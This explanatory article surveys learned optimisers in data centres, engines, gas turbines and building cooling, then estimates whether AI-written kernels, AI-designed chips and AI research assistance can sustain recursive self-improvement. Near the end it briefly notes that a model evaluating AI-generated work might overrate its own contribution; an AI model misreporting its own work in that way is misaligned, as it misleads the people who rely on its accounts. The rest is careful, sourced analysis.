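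In *Performance Prediction for Large Systems via Text-to-Text Regression* (2025), Akhauri, Lewandowski and colleagues trained a small language model as a surrogate for this simulator. The model reads a text description of the cluster, including the time, the scheduler's settings, the types of machine and the jobs, and writes the predicted efficiency digit by digit. It has 60 million weights, far fewer than a chatbot, and was trained on cluster records instead of ordinary prose. Text suits the task because the numbers of jobs and machine types vary between clusters, which makes the data hard to fit into a table with fixed columns.

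The model ranked outcomes almost as the simulator did, with an average rank correlation of 0.9 and a best of 0.99. After training on many clusters, it needed only 512 examples to adapt to a new one. Akhauri and colleagues also report an average squared error 100 times lower than tabular methods could achieve. That comparison assumes the tabular method is given only the scheduler's settings, so much of the advantage comes from having more information. In the main tests, the test cases came from the same months as the training cases, which makes prediction easier than it would be for the following month.

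When the model is run several times on the same cluster, its predictions vary more in cases where its error tends to be larger, so the variation can indicate how reliable they are. Akhauri and Song (2025), in *Simulating large systems with Regression Language Models*, suggest that Google could use the fast predictions when they agree and go back to the slow simulator when they don't. The paper doesn't report that the model helps to run live clusters. The model also doesn't learn in use, since people have to fine-tune it for each new cluster.

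## Engines, turbines and cooling plants

Engineers use machine learning to design engine parts, to calibrate finished engines and, mostly in research, to control engines while they run. Learned models also adjust gas turbines in power stations and cooling plants in large buildings. Engineers stop training most of these models before anyone relies on them, because a single bad command can wreck an engine, whereas a bad packing rule wastes some of a data centre's capacity.

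### Designing a part with fewer simulations

Before building a new part, engineers usually simulate it with computational fluid dynamics (CFD). The program divides the space inside the engine into small cells and calculates the flow, temperature and combustion in each one over many short time steps.

Posch, Gößnitzer and colleagues (2023), in *Finding the Optimum Design of Large Gas Engines Prechambers*, used computational fluid dynamics (CFD) to design prechambers, the small chambers where combustion starts before jets of hot gas ignite the main charge. Prechambers let the engine run on a lean mixture of gas and air, which is efficient and produces low emissions. Testing many shapes on a real engine is slow and expensive, and detailed simulations are also slow, so they calculated the average flow instead of every eddy and used Bayesian optimisation to choose which shapes to simulate.

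Engineers can also train a surrogate model on a few simulations and run a large search on the surrogate. *Application of an automated machine learning-genetic algorithm (AutoML-GA)* (2021), from Argonne National Laboratory and the company Parallel Works, describes a method that fits a surrogate to a small set of CFD simulations. A genetic algorithm then breeds and selects designs, using the surrogate to score them.

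Suppose one simulation takes 12 hours, and the genetic algorithm tries 100 designs in each of 50 generations. Simulating all 5,000 designs one after another would take almost seven years. If the engineers instead run 60 simulations to train the surrogate and 20 more to check the most promising designs, the simulations take 40 days. The checks matter because the search tends to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

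A surrogate's accuracy depends on its hyperparameters, settings such as the number of layers in a neural network. The Argonne method tunes them automatically with Bayesian optimisation. It found a better design with fewer CFD simulations than the same method with default hyperparameters, which the engineers say are often far from optimal. The comparison shows that tuning the surrogate helps, but not that the method beats other ways of searching. CFD only simulates the engine, so somebody still has to build the part and test it.

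### The tables inside an engine controller

A finished engine needs settings for every speed and load, such as how much fuel to inject, when to inject it and how much air to let in. Its electronic controller looks most of them up in tables, which engineers call maps. A small part of a table for injection timing might look like this, in degrees of crankshaft rotation before the piston reaches the top:

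| Engine speed | 25% load | 50% load | 75% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 rpm | 2° | 3° | 5° |
| 2,000 rpm | 3° | 4° | 6° |
| 2,500 rpm | 5° | 6° | 8° |

At 2,250 rpm and 50% load, the controller uses 5°, halfway between 4° and 6°. Other tables add corrections for conditions such as cold weather or thin mountain air.

Filling in these tables is called calibration. Bayesian optimisation can help because each test takes time on a test bench. Suppose engineers want to use less fuel at 2,000 rpm and 50% load without exceeding 2.2 grams of nitrogen oxides (NOx) per kilowatt-hour. Injecting earlier saves fuel but makes the combustion hotter, which produces more NOx. They have tested two timings so far. At 4°, the engine used 215 grams of fuel per kilowatt-hour and emitted 1.4 grams of NOx, within the limit. At 12°, it used 203 grams of fuel but emitted 2.8 grams of NOx.

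The program fits one surrogate to the fuel figures and another to the NOx figures. For each untested timing, it multiplies the expected fuel saving by the probability of meeting the limit:

| Timing | Predicted fuel (g) | Expected saving (g) | Predicted NOx (g) | Chance of meeting the limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 212 | 3 | 1.75 ± 0.15 | 99.9% | 3.0 |
| 8° | 209 | 6 | 2.10 ± 0.20 | 69% | 4.1 |
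| 10° | 206 | 9 | 2.45 ± 0.15 | 5% | 0.4 |

The program tries 8°. The engine uses 208 grams of fuel but emits 2.3 grams of NOx, slightly over the limit. The test still helps, because the surrogates can now predict results between the tested settings more accurately. At 7°, they predict 209.6 grams of fuel and a 96% chance of meeting the limit, for a score of 5.2, compared with 3.7 at 6°. The program tries 7° and measures 209.5 grams of fuel and 2.1 grams of NOx. After two more tests, the engine uses 2.6% less fuel and stays within the limit.

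The engineers can't just write 7° into the table, because the neighbouring cells still hold 3° and 6°, and the timing would jump back and forth as the load changed. They have to tune the neighbours too and smooth the result. A real calibration also covers several settings at once, and a manufacturer may need a separate one for every version of a vehicle.

### Reinforcement learning that ends as a table

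In *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to improve the table that sets the amount of air for a two-litre diesel engine, then removed the network. Too little air leaves fuel partly burnt and produces soot, while too much raises the combustion temperature, which increases NOx. The tests used a real controller, but a computer simulated the engine and the car.

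The policy takes the engine speed and the amount of injected fuel as inputs, then adds a small correction to the table's value. The reward is the negative of a weighted sum of NOx, soot and the error in boost pressure, the pressure the turbocharger builds up. After a round of training, the team permanently adds the best policy's correction for each cell to the table. If a cell holds 500 milligrams of air per stroke and the policy subtracts 40, the next round starts from 460. Small corrections keep the simulated engine close to settings that already work, but large changes take several rounds.

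The team ran five rounds totalling 2,463 drives, all over the same seven-minute part of a standard emissions test. This took 295 hours of simulated driving and 116 hours of training. Training started from a deliberately poor table, and NOx fell from more than 3.5 grams per drive to 1.05 grams. The best policy scored −570.6, compared with −574.9 for the table in the production controller, and produced less NOx but more soot than that table.

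A difference of less than 1% doesn't support the paper's claim of "better calibrations in significantly less time". The better score also came from the policy with the neural network still connected, and converting that policy to a table loses some precision. Kampmeier and colleagues trained and tested on the same stretch of driving, at mostly low and medium loads, and they don't report how long engineers would have needed. In the body of the paper, they more cautiously call the new calibration competitive with the old one. The result is still useful because the method recovered a production-quality table from a poor one, and engineers can inspect every value in it.

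Extremum seeking, an older method that uses no neural network, has already done a similar job on a real engine. Versmissen, Vlaswinkel and Willems (2026), in *Experimental demonstration of safe and automated in-cylinder pressure shaping*, applied it to one cylinder of a modified heavy-duty engine that burns diesel and gasoline. The program slightly varies the injection timing and the share of gasoline, each at its own frequency, and measures how the cylinder pressure responds. It then moves both settings in the direction that brings the pressure curve closer to that of an ideal engine.

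The ideal curve worked well here as a proxy for efficiency. Within four minutes, the search settled close to the settings with the highest measured efficiency. In another test, the search kept peak pressure within a limit by removing the part of each step that would have exceeded it. Versmissen and colleagues ran the engine at a constant 1,200 rpm. At four minutes per point, a table with 100 operating points would take about seven hours, if the search worked equally well at all of them.

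### Learning on a running engine

Training a policy directly on an engine is riskier, because the policy has to try actions before it can learn which ones are bad. *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Control for Hydrogen Diesel Dual-Fuel Engines* (2025) notes that most published results come from detailed simulations, and that policies trained in simulation are hard to transfer to real engines.

Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, trained a policy on a half-litre, single-cylinder research engine at RWTH Aachen University. The engine compresses a mixture of fuel, air and leftover exhaust gas until it ignites without a spark. This is efficient and produces low emissions, but the exhaust gas left from one cycle affects the next. Pressure that rises too quickly can damage the engine, and a misfire can stop it.

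At 1,500 rpm, a cycle lasts 80 milliseconds. For each cycle, the policy uses eight numbers, including the last cycle's pressure and the target load, to set the amounts of gasoline, ethanol and leftover exhaust gas. It runs on a Raspberry Pi, a small hobby computer, which sends the three settings to the engine's control unit.

A separate program in the control unit blocks unsafe settings. The team first ran a measuring program for 68,000 cycles to find the limits. It started from safe settings and moved away from them in fixed directions, in small steps, until the pressure rose too fast or the engine misfired. Because combustion varies from cycle to cycle, the program repeated the measurements and averaged the limits.

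During training, the safety program compares each proposed action with the limits in the nearest measured directions. Suppose two equally close directions have limits of 0.5 and 0.7, on a scale where 0 is the safe starting point and 1 is the end of the permitted range. The program averages the limits to get 0.6 and adds a tolerance of 0.15, so it allows a distance of up to 0.75. If the policy proposes an action at a distance of 1, the program moves it straight back towards the starting point to 0.75, sends the adjusted action to the engine and penalises the policy. The tolerance lets the policy make small mistakes and learn from them.

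For one typical set of conditions, the program had to replace 88.5% of the policy's actions after 2,000 cycles, 53.2% after 12,500 and 12.9% after 27,000. Performance levelled off after about 50,000 cycles, or roughly two hours including pauses. Bedei and colleagues then compared the policy with their earlier neural-network controller:

| | Reinforcement learning | Earlier controller |
|---|---|---|
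| Typical error in load (bar) | 0.137 | 0.107 |
| Cycles over the pressure-rise limit | 19 | 330 |
| Thermal efficiency | 30.2% | 28.8% |

The policy followed the target load a little less accurately than the earlier controller but broke the pressure limit far less often. Part of this advantage comes from the reward, which penalised fast pressure rises, whereas the earlier controller couldn't take the limit into account. The policy also needed more than two hours of preparation, because measuring the limits took more cycles than the training did.

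In a second test, the team raised the target share of energy from ethanol to 50%. They had not measured the engine's limits under these conditions, so they switched the safety program off. They started from the policy already trained to stay within the limits and made it explore less. After 120,000 more cycles, the typical error in the ethanol share had fallen from 35 to 4 percentage points. The engine exceeded the pressure limit 4 times in the final test run, compared with 159 at the start, but it followed the target load less accurately.

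The second test shows that a policy can adapt to a new fuel mix without learning from scratch. It is weaker evidence that adaptation is safe without a safety program, since it covers one run on one research engine. The policy that broke the limit 159 times at the start of this test was apparently the same one that broke it 19 times in the earlier comparison, so the number of violations also seems to vary a lot between test runs.

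### Gas turbines

Companies already sell software that tunes gas turbines. A turbine burns cleanly only within a narrow range of flame temperatures. A hotter flame produces more NOx, and a cooler one produces more carbon monoxide and can make the pressure in the combustion chamber oscillate. The best settings change with the weather, the composition of the gas and wear on the turbine. Technicians usually retune turbines by hand for the season, which takes a few days, according to the trade magazine Power. The settings are then efficient only in the conditions they tuned for.

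GE Digital (2022) introduced Autonomous Tuning, software for aeroderivative turbines, which manufacturers adapt from aircraft engines. GE Vernova's *Gas Turbine Performance Software* explains that the program explores a turbine's operating range and builds a machine-learning model of it. The program then uses the model every two seconds to find the best flame temperature and the best split of fuel between the burners.

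The maker claims that power plants using the software have cut carbon monoxide by 14%, "nitrous oxide" (it probably means NOx) by 10–14%, and fuel and carbon dioxide by 0.5–1%. It also says the software can pay for itself in under a year. These figures come from a product announcement, and nobody seems to have tested them independently, as researchers have done with AlphaChip. The fuel saving, at least, is small enough to be plausible. A plant that spends $20 million a year on fuel would save $100,000 to $200,000.

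A model with fixed weights also recommends new settings when the temperature changes, so new settings every two seconds don't necessarily mean that the model is learning. Google's VM scheduler similarly revises its predictions as a VM gets older. GE Vernova's description of exploring first and optimising afterwards suggests that its model may also stay fixed while optimising, though the software responds to wear too, which may require updating the model. Whether or not the model is updated, the turbine's own safety-critical controls limit the software, according to GE Vernova's *The Benefit of AI/ML Solutions for Aeroderivative Gas Turbine Efficiency*.

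### From Google's data centres to other buildings

DeepMind began working on the cooling of Google's data centres in 2016, and a learned system later controlled some of the cooling directly. The best-documented test of the approach is described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Luo, Paduraru and colleagues worked with Trane, which makes building controls, to adapt the method for a university campus and for a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic.

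In a large building's cooling plant, chillers cool circulating water the way a refrigerator does, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors. The plant's ordinary controller follows rules that engineers wrote. Every five minutes, the learned system, BCOOLER, recommends up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which machines to run.

BCOOLER generates about 100,000 combinations of actions that satisfy 59 fixed rules. A group of neural networks predicts each combination's energy use and its effect on 24 measurements that must stay within limits, such as water temperature. For example, the water might have to stay at or below 8 °C. Combination A would use 300 kilowatts, with a predicted peak of 7.9 °C, and combination B would use 320 kilowatts, with a predicted peak of 7.4 °C. Both peaks have an uncertainty of 0.3 °C. If BCOOLER adds the uncertainty to the prediction, A could reach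 8.2 °C, so it chooses B. Occasionally it picks a combination with an uncertain outcome to collect new data.

The networks retrain each day on all the data collected so far. Old records from the ordinary controller were less useful than expected, because its rules had produced the same settings over and over. Networks trained on those records often predicted energy use from the weather and the demand for cooling alone, which was accurate for the old data but didn't help in choosing better settings. The team therefore favoured data that BCOOLER had generated, and tested whether the networks responded to changes the way cooling experts expected.

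To measure the savings, the team alternated daily between BCOOLER and the ordinary controller for three months at each site. They left out the first two hours after every switch and compared only hours with similar weather and demand. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it exceeded the limits about as often as the ordinary controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports the 9% saving for the campus and the 13% saving for the commercial building.

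Part of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder. For example, if the towers use 10 kilowatts more but supply the chillers with colder water, the chillers might use 40 kilowatts less, and the whole plant saves 30 kilowatts. Rules that treat each machine separately can miss this saving.

This comparison is stronger evidence than that for the turbine software, since both controllers ran the same plants in similar conditions. Trane had improved the ordinary controller before the test, so the savings could be larger at a typical plant. But BCOOLER saved less in hot weather and at high demand, when the machines run near full capacity and the controller has fewer choices. The tests took place while the weather was changing between warm and cool, so the saving over a whole year could be smaller, especially in a hot climate.

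The savings also grew during the experiment. This could mean that BCOOLER was learning, but Luo and colleagues also fixed software faults along the way, and the cooler autumn weather left more room for improvement. They couldn't separate these causes, because testing each version would have taken months.

The 2026 survey still relies on these two experiments as its case for reinforcement learning in commercial cooling, and notes that they were not a broad, lasting rollout. It counts Google's data centres as a confirmed case only if a public primary source shows that they used reinforcement learning rather than predictive control, in which a program predicts the results of possible actions and picks the best. The difference between the two methods is small here, because BCOOLER also chooses actions by prediction, and Luo and colleagues say their core algorithm is similar to the one in the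 data centres.

### Why most models stop learning

The consequences of a mistake explain much of the difference between engines and cooling plants. A bad decision by BCOOLER wastes some electricity or lets the building warm up slowly, and the ordinary controller can take over. In an engine, a bad decision may cause damage within one cycle, before a person could react.

Tests also lose much of their value if the system changes afterwards. A car maker tests a vehicle's emissions on a fixed driving cycle, then sells thousands of cars with the same tables of engine settings. If each car kept adjusting its own tables, the result would describe only the tested car on the day of the test. It would also be harder to repeat a test to find a fault, since the second run would use different settings from the first.

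Aircraft certification is also a legal reason not to let an engine controller retrain itself in flight. An authority approves a particular program based on its test results, which may no longer apply if the program's weights change. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's main guidance on the subject, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, covers systems that assist people (Level 1) and systems that work with people as a team (Level 2). A controller that retrained itself in flight would fit neither description well, since no person would be involved in the changes.

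This guidance dates from March 2024, and EASA has since started turning it into rules. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reports that EASA opened its first proposal to three months of public comment in November 2025. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025), the proposal sets out a general framework for the same two levels, covering supervised and unsupervised learning. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 that would apply the framework to the regulations for each area of aviation.

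To certify a system that keeps learning, a manufacturer would need to show that every version it might turn into is safe, or put a fixed program around it that blocks dangerous actions. The second option is more practical, and the systems that adapt during operation mostly use some form of it:

| System | What changes during operation | What limits the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Kampmeier's engine table | Nothing in the finished table | Engineers can check every value before use |
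| Extremum seeking | Injection timing and the share of gasoline | Fixed ranges and a limit on peak pressure |
| Autonomous Tuning | Flame temperature and fuel split; possibly the model | The turbine's safety-critical controls |
| BCOOLER | The settings every five minutes and the weights every day | Fixed rules on actions; the ordinary controller takes over if no action is safe |

Of these, BCOOLER is the clearest case of a model that keeps learning in use. It retrains automatically each day on data produced by its own choices. However, people chose its inputs, objective and training method, and they had to correct some limits during the experiment because neither BCOOLER nor the ordinary controller could meet them.

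## Optimisers that speed up the making of AI

An optimiser that improves the software or chips used to make AI can contribute to further improvements in AI, whereas the electricity BCOOLER saves in a commercial building doesn't make BCOOLER any better at cooling. A faster kernel shortens the training of the next language model, which may then find further improvements. Google, OpenAI and Meta all report that AI has written faster kernels for them. It is much less certain that these gains lead to more gains, and an estimate from September 2026 suggests that the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself.

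### How 23% became 1%

Much of the work of training a language model is multiplying large matrices. An AI chip can't hold whole matrices in its fast memory, so the kernel cuts them into tiles and multiplies them tile by tile. To multiply two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices, the chip reads about 34 million numbers from slow memory if the tiles are 64 by 64, but only about 17 million if they are 128 by 128. Larger tiles may not fit in fast memory, though, and they waste work at the edges if the matrix doesn't divide evenly. The best size depends on the matrices and the chip, so kernels use a heuristic to choose it.

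AlphaEvolve searched for a better heuristic for a kernel in Gemini. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it worked only from measured running times, without any details of the hardware. The new heuristic made the kernel 23% faster on average, and Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

The two figures are consistent if the kernel took up about 5% of training time. A program that runs 23% faster needs about 19% less time, and 19% of 5% is about 1%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only about 5%. This is an example of Amdahl's law, by which the saving from speeding up one part of a process is limited by the share of time that part takes.

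AlphaEvolve shortened training runs by 1%, which is worth a lot of money at Google's scale. It also reduced the engineering work on kernels from weeks to days. In another test, it made FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for language models, up to 32.5% faster by editing low-level GPU instructions that a compiler had already optimised. In its announcement, Google didn't report how much time this would save on a whole model.

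### AI-written kernels at OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI reports larger gains on Jalapeño, its own chip, but says they don't apply to a full model. AI-written code for some of the attention and mixture-of-experts blocks in GPT-OSS, a language model with public weights, ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human experts' versions. If those blocks took up 40% of the running time, for example, the whole model would run 15% to 22% faster. The chip was also new, so the experts had probably had less time to tune their code than Google's engineers had with Gemini.

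Jalapeño is an inference chip, so faster kernels on it can't shorten training directly, but they could help by letting AI agents do research faster. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes a similar gain in the software that runs OpenAI's models. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.5 found a better way to divide up the work of generating text, which made generation more than 20% faster.

*KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system that Meta uses in production to write kernels for its advertising and recommendation models, which run on chips from NVIDIA and AMD and on Meta's own chip, MTIA. Writing a kernel for one type of chip used to take an expert two to eight weeks, and the system reduces this to hours. Like AlphaEvolve, it combines language models with a search program. It scores each kernel by dividing the running time of the standard PyTorch version by that of the new kernel, and a kernel that gives wrong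 results scores zero. The system also keeps a library of notes on each chip, because the language models were not trained on code for Meta's private designs.

The resulting kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the PyTorch versions. Those versions are easier to beat than kernels written by experts, against which Meta's team claims only "competitive" performance. Having a kernel at all sometimes matters more than its speed. When MTIA lacked kernels for preparing the data, Meta had to do that step on separate machines, and the time within which 99% of requests finished rose from 61 to 97 milliseconds.

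Most of Meta's gains don't improve the language models that produced them. Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own language models writes the kernels, which mainly speed up models that rank adverts. A faster advertising model can't write better kernels, though it may earn Meta money to spend on chips. The paper calls the search process "self-improving", but the process adds to a store of kernels and notes without changing the language models.

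| System | What became faster | Reported gain | Does the gain reach the model that found it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | A kernel for training Gemini | 23% | Yes, when Google trains the next Gemini |
| OpenAI's models on Jalapeño | Selected blocks of GPT-OSS | 1.5 to 1.8 times | Not in the published test |
| GPT-5.5 | Text generation | More than 20% | Probably, in use |
| KernelEvolve | Kernels for Meta's models | 1.25 to 17 times | Mostly not |

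### A simple model of the loop

Suppose a first improvement makes training faster by x, and the better model that results finds another improvement of r times x. The model after that finds r times as much again, and so on. The gains add up to:

```
x + rx + r²x + r³x + ... = x / (1 - r)     if r is below 1
```

If r is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit. A 1% cut in training time is about the same as a 1% rise in training speed, so AlphaEvolve's kernel gives x = 1%:

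| r | Total after five gains | Total in the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11% | 1.11% |
| 0.5 | 1.94% | 2% |
| 0.9 | 4.1% | 10% |
| 1 | 5% | No limit |
| 1.2 | 7.4% | No limit |

With r at 0.1, the feedback adds little to the original gain. Even with r at 0.9, an initial gain of 1% levels off at a total of 10%.

The value of r depends on several assumptions, including what Google does with the time it saves. If it trains the same model for less money and spends the difference elsewhere, r is zero.

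*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, rises by about 6.5 points when training computing grows by a factor of 2.7. At that rate, 1% more computing adds about 0.065 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the kernel would add about a fifteenth of that difference if Google used the time saved for more training.

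The slightly better model then has to find more improvements than the old one would have. Larger language models helped AlphaEvolve in Google's ablation tests, but a difference of 0.065 points would be very hard to detect in a search that depends so much on chance.

There must also be room for further improvement. After the improvement already made, the kernel takes up about 4.4% of Gemini's training time. Even if r were exactly 1, AlphaEvolve could save another 1% of training time only about four times before the kernel took no time. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about kernels in general. A kernel that already uses 50% of what the chip can do can at most double in speed, whereas other kinds of algorithm have improved by orders of magnitude. For AlphaEvolve's work on this one kernel, r is therefore probably much closer to 0 than to 1, although nobody seems to have measured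 it.

A higher r is more plausible for AI research as a whole, because a better model can also help with experiments, training methods and data. But r does not measure how quickly gains arrive. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds two quantities to a similar loop: how much harder improvements become as AI advances, and how long a gain takes to speed up research. If r stays at 1.2 and the first gain is 1%, training speed doubles after 17 gains. The doubling comes eight years after the first gain if each round takes six months, and 48 years after it if each round takes three years.

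### Why chips slow the loop

Engineers can start using a new kernel as soon as it passes its tests, but a new chip has to go through a factory. In Google's 2023 account of developing a TPU, which Müssig reports, the process takes at least three years. The dates for Jalapeño, put together from several reports, allow a rough comparison:

| Phase | Google's account | Jalapeño |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 6 to 12 months | A few months, from late 2024 |
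| Detailed design | 12 months | 9 months, to November 2025 |
| Tape-out and first manufacture | 6 months | 6 months, to May 2026 |
| Increase to volume production | 12 months | Expected to continue through 2027 |

AlphaChip placed one TPU block in 24 hours, a task that had taken six to eight person-weeks. If one engineer does this work while everyone else waits, automating it saves at most eight weeks, or about 5% of three years. Engineers normally work on different blocks at the same time, so automating the other blocks reduces labour more than it shortens the schedule. If all 37 blocks in Google's comparison needed six to eight person-weeks each, they would take one engineer four to six years.

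AI could in principle speed up much more than placement. If it eliminated the whole detailed design phase, Google's three years would become two. If it also eliminated the concept phase, 18 months would remain, about half the original time. Müssig explains that the last two phases can hardly be shortened and tend to get longer. In a modern process, it takes three to four months to turn a blank wafer into one that is ready for cutting into chips, and packaging comes after that.

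Jalapeño suggests that a team can achieve part of this saving. OpenAI took about a year to get from the first architecture to tape-out, compared with 18 to 24 months in Google's account, but the first chips took another six months to arrive. If volume production takes a further year, as it does at Google, the whole project will take about 30 months instead of 36 to 42. AI was only one of several reasons for the difference.

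A chip can bring a much larger gain than a kernel. In OpenAI's tests on three public models, Jalapeño did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the comparison systems, based on the chips' rated power. But the AI-designed circuits mostly reduced the area of individual blocks by around 10%, so people's choice of architecture probably accounts for most of the advantage.

Companies also overlap their chip generations. OpenAI says its second chip is "deep in development", although it doesn't plan to put the first into service until the end of 2026. New chips can therefore appear more often than every three years. The loop is still delayed, because a model that runs on the first chip comes too late to influence the early decisions about the second.

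### Ricursive Intelligence

One company has made this loop its business plan. Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who led the work on AlphaChip, launched Ricursive Intelligence (2025) in December 2025 with the aim to "close the recursive self-improvement loop between AI and the chips that fuel it". Its models would design chips, and developers would use those chips to train better models. (Richard Socher's start-up Recursive, which has a similar name and also works on self-improving AI, is a different company.)

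Ricursive has raised $335 million from investors. The investment firm Sequoia Capital led its $35 million launch round, and a $300 million round in January 2026 valued the company at $4 billion. NVIDIA's venture arm was among the investors. CIOL's *Ricursive’s $4B Valuation Tests Investor Faith in AI-Designed Chips* noted at the time that the company had no chip on the market and that its case rested on the founders' earlier work rather than public benchmarks or products.

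Infobae's *Startup de exGoogle recaudó 300 millones de dólares* (2026) reports that Ricursive optimises a whole chip at once, whereas AlphaChip places one block at a time. Optimising the whole chip could help because the best layout for one block may be bad for its neighbours, but it also makes the search much larger. At a conference in October, the founders said the method produces wavy layouts and promised to share more later.

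Goldie also said that if a chip took a week to design, companies could afford custom chips for many more purposes, such as space or augmented reality. That is a good argument for cheaper design, but a weaker one for a faster loop between chips and AI, because a chip designed in a week would still need about 18 months to reach full production, according to Google.

She argues that better chips are needed because demand for computing will grow at least 10,000-fold in five years. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year, or roughly 390-fold over five years. If both figures are right, supply will fall short by a factor of about 25, even with the usual improvements in chips. However, the demand figure is a forecast from someone who sells a solution.

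In November 2026, Ricursive released Ripple-65B, a language model with 65 billion weights, under an open licence that lets anyone download and use it. DonanımHaber, a Turkish technology site, describes it as a general-purpose version of the model in Ricursive's chip-design platform. The company trained it from scratch on 12 trillion tokens, with a research budget of $32 million. Ricursive says the model scored 80.52 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of coding agents, which would be a record for an American model with public weights. The previous best was 80.1, from a model more than seven times the size.

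The score is evidence that Ricursive can train a good coding model at a moderate cost, although the lead of 0.42 points is small and the company ran the tests itself. The score doesn't show how well the model designs chips. The article reports no layout, PPA figure or comparison with a commercial placer, and the speed test ran on NVIDIA's chips. To close its loop, Ricursive would have to design a chip, have it manufactured, train a model on it and show that this model designs a better chip than the previous model did. It hasn't publicly shown the first of these steps.

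### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much their models contribute to AI research. These could be more informative about r than any single kernel, but they mostly measure how companies use AI rather than how much faster research has become.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates research tasks on a scale that the research institute Epoch AI developed. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, gives the main results for August 2026:

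| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research and development |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or higher | Large parts of a task, at least under close human direction | More than 90% |
| AL4 | Most of a task from a general instruction, while a person supervises | 26%, up from less than 1% in February |
| AL5 | The whole task, with no person involved | None |

The rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is fast, but the index is a prototype. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic built it from internal records such as Slack messages, which may describe some kinds of work better than others. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* says there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky. A model might overrate its own contribution, and a newer model might rate the same work differently.

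Even a perfectly accurate index wouldn't measure speed. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be about 1.35 times as fast, by Amdahl's law. The real figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower, because supervising and checking take time. Anthropic has already run into this limit with its code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

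Anthropic has also asked its staff how useful Claude is. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed an Anthropic report from February that relied on one of these surveys. It concluded that the results provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the wording of the questions and people's difficulty in judging such effects. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR was reviewing the earlier survey, not the index, but later surveys may have similar problems.

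In July 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%. The growth shows that OpenAI considers the models worth much more of its computing than before, but it doesn't measure how many useful results they produced.

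Neither company claims to have reached recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines it as an AI system being able to design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". This test is stricter than r because it requires full autonomy, whereas gains could build on each other while people still do part of the work. It is also weaker, because a fully automated system could pass it while making smaller improvements each time.

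### Is the feedback strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether r has reached 1 for AI research as a whole. They look for a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if companies stop adding people and chips. Their condition is that the product of three numbers is greater than 1, and this product plays the same role as r:

| Number | What it measures | Estimate |
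|---|---|---|
| Return to research | Percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from 1% more research effort | 1 |
| Effect of AI on research | Rise in research effort per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 0.09 |
| Effect of efficiency on AI | Index points gained when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 2.7 | 6.5 |

Algorithmic efficiency here means how little computing it takes to train a model of a given ability. The return to research is 1 because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The earlier estimate for the kernel is based on the third number.

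The middle number is the most uncertain. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI gave engineers little or no measurable benefit. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

The product is 1 × 0.09 × 6.5 = 0.585. With that value, a 1% gain would eventually grow to about 2.4% and then stop. For the product to reach 1, each point on the index would have to raise research effort by about 15%, so over 16 points researchers would have become more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough". AI progress can still continue, since companies are still adding people and chips.

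The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say themselves. In a separate METR survey, technical workers put their gain at 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain gives about 4.4% per point and brings r down to about 0.3. Productivity on engineering tasks also overstates the effect on research, because research needs computing for experiments as well as labour. (Cunningham works at METR, whose doubts about such surveys apply to these figures too.)

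Other inputs could push the result in the opposite direction. Estimates of yearly progress in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold, depending partly on which parts of the training process they include. With the other numbers unchanged, this choice alone can change the conclusion:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in research effort | Return to research | r |
|---|---|---|---|
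| 3-fold (used in the paper) | 3-fold | 1 | 0.59 |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.14 | 0.67 |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.10 | 1.23 |
| 10-fold | 10-fold | 1 | 0.59 |

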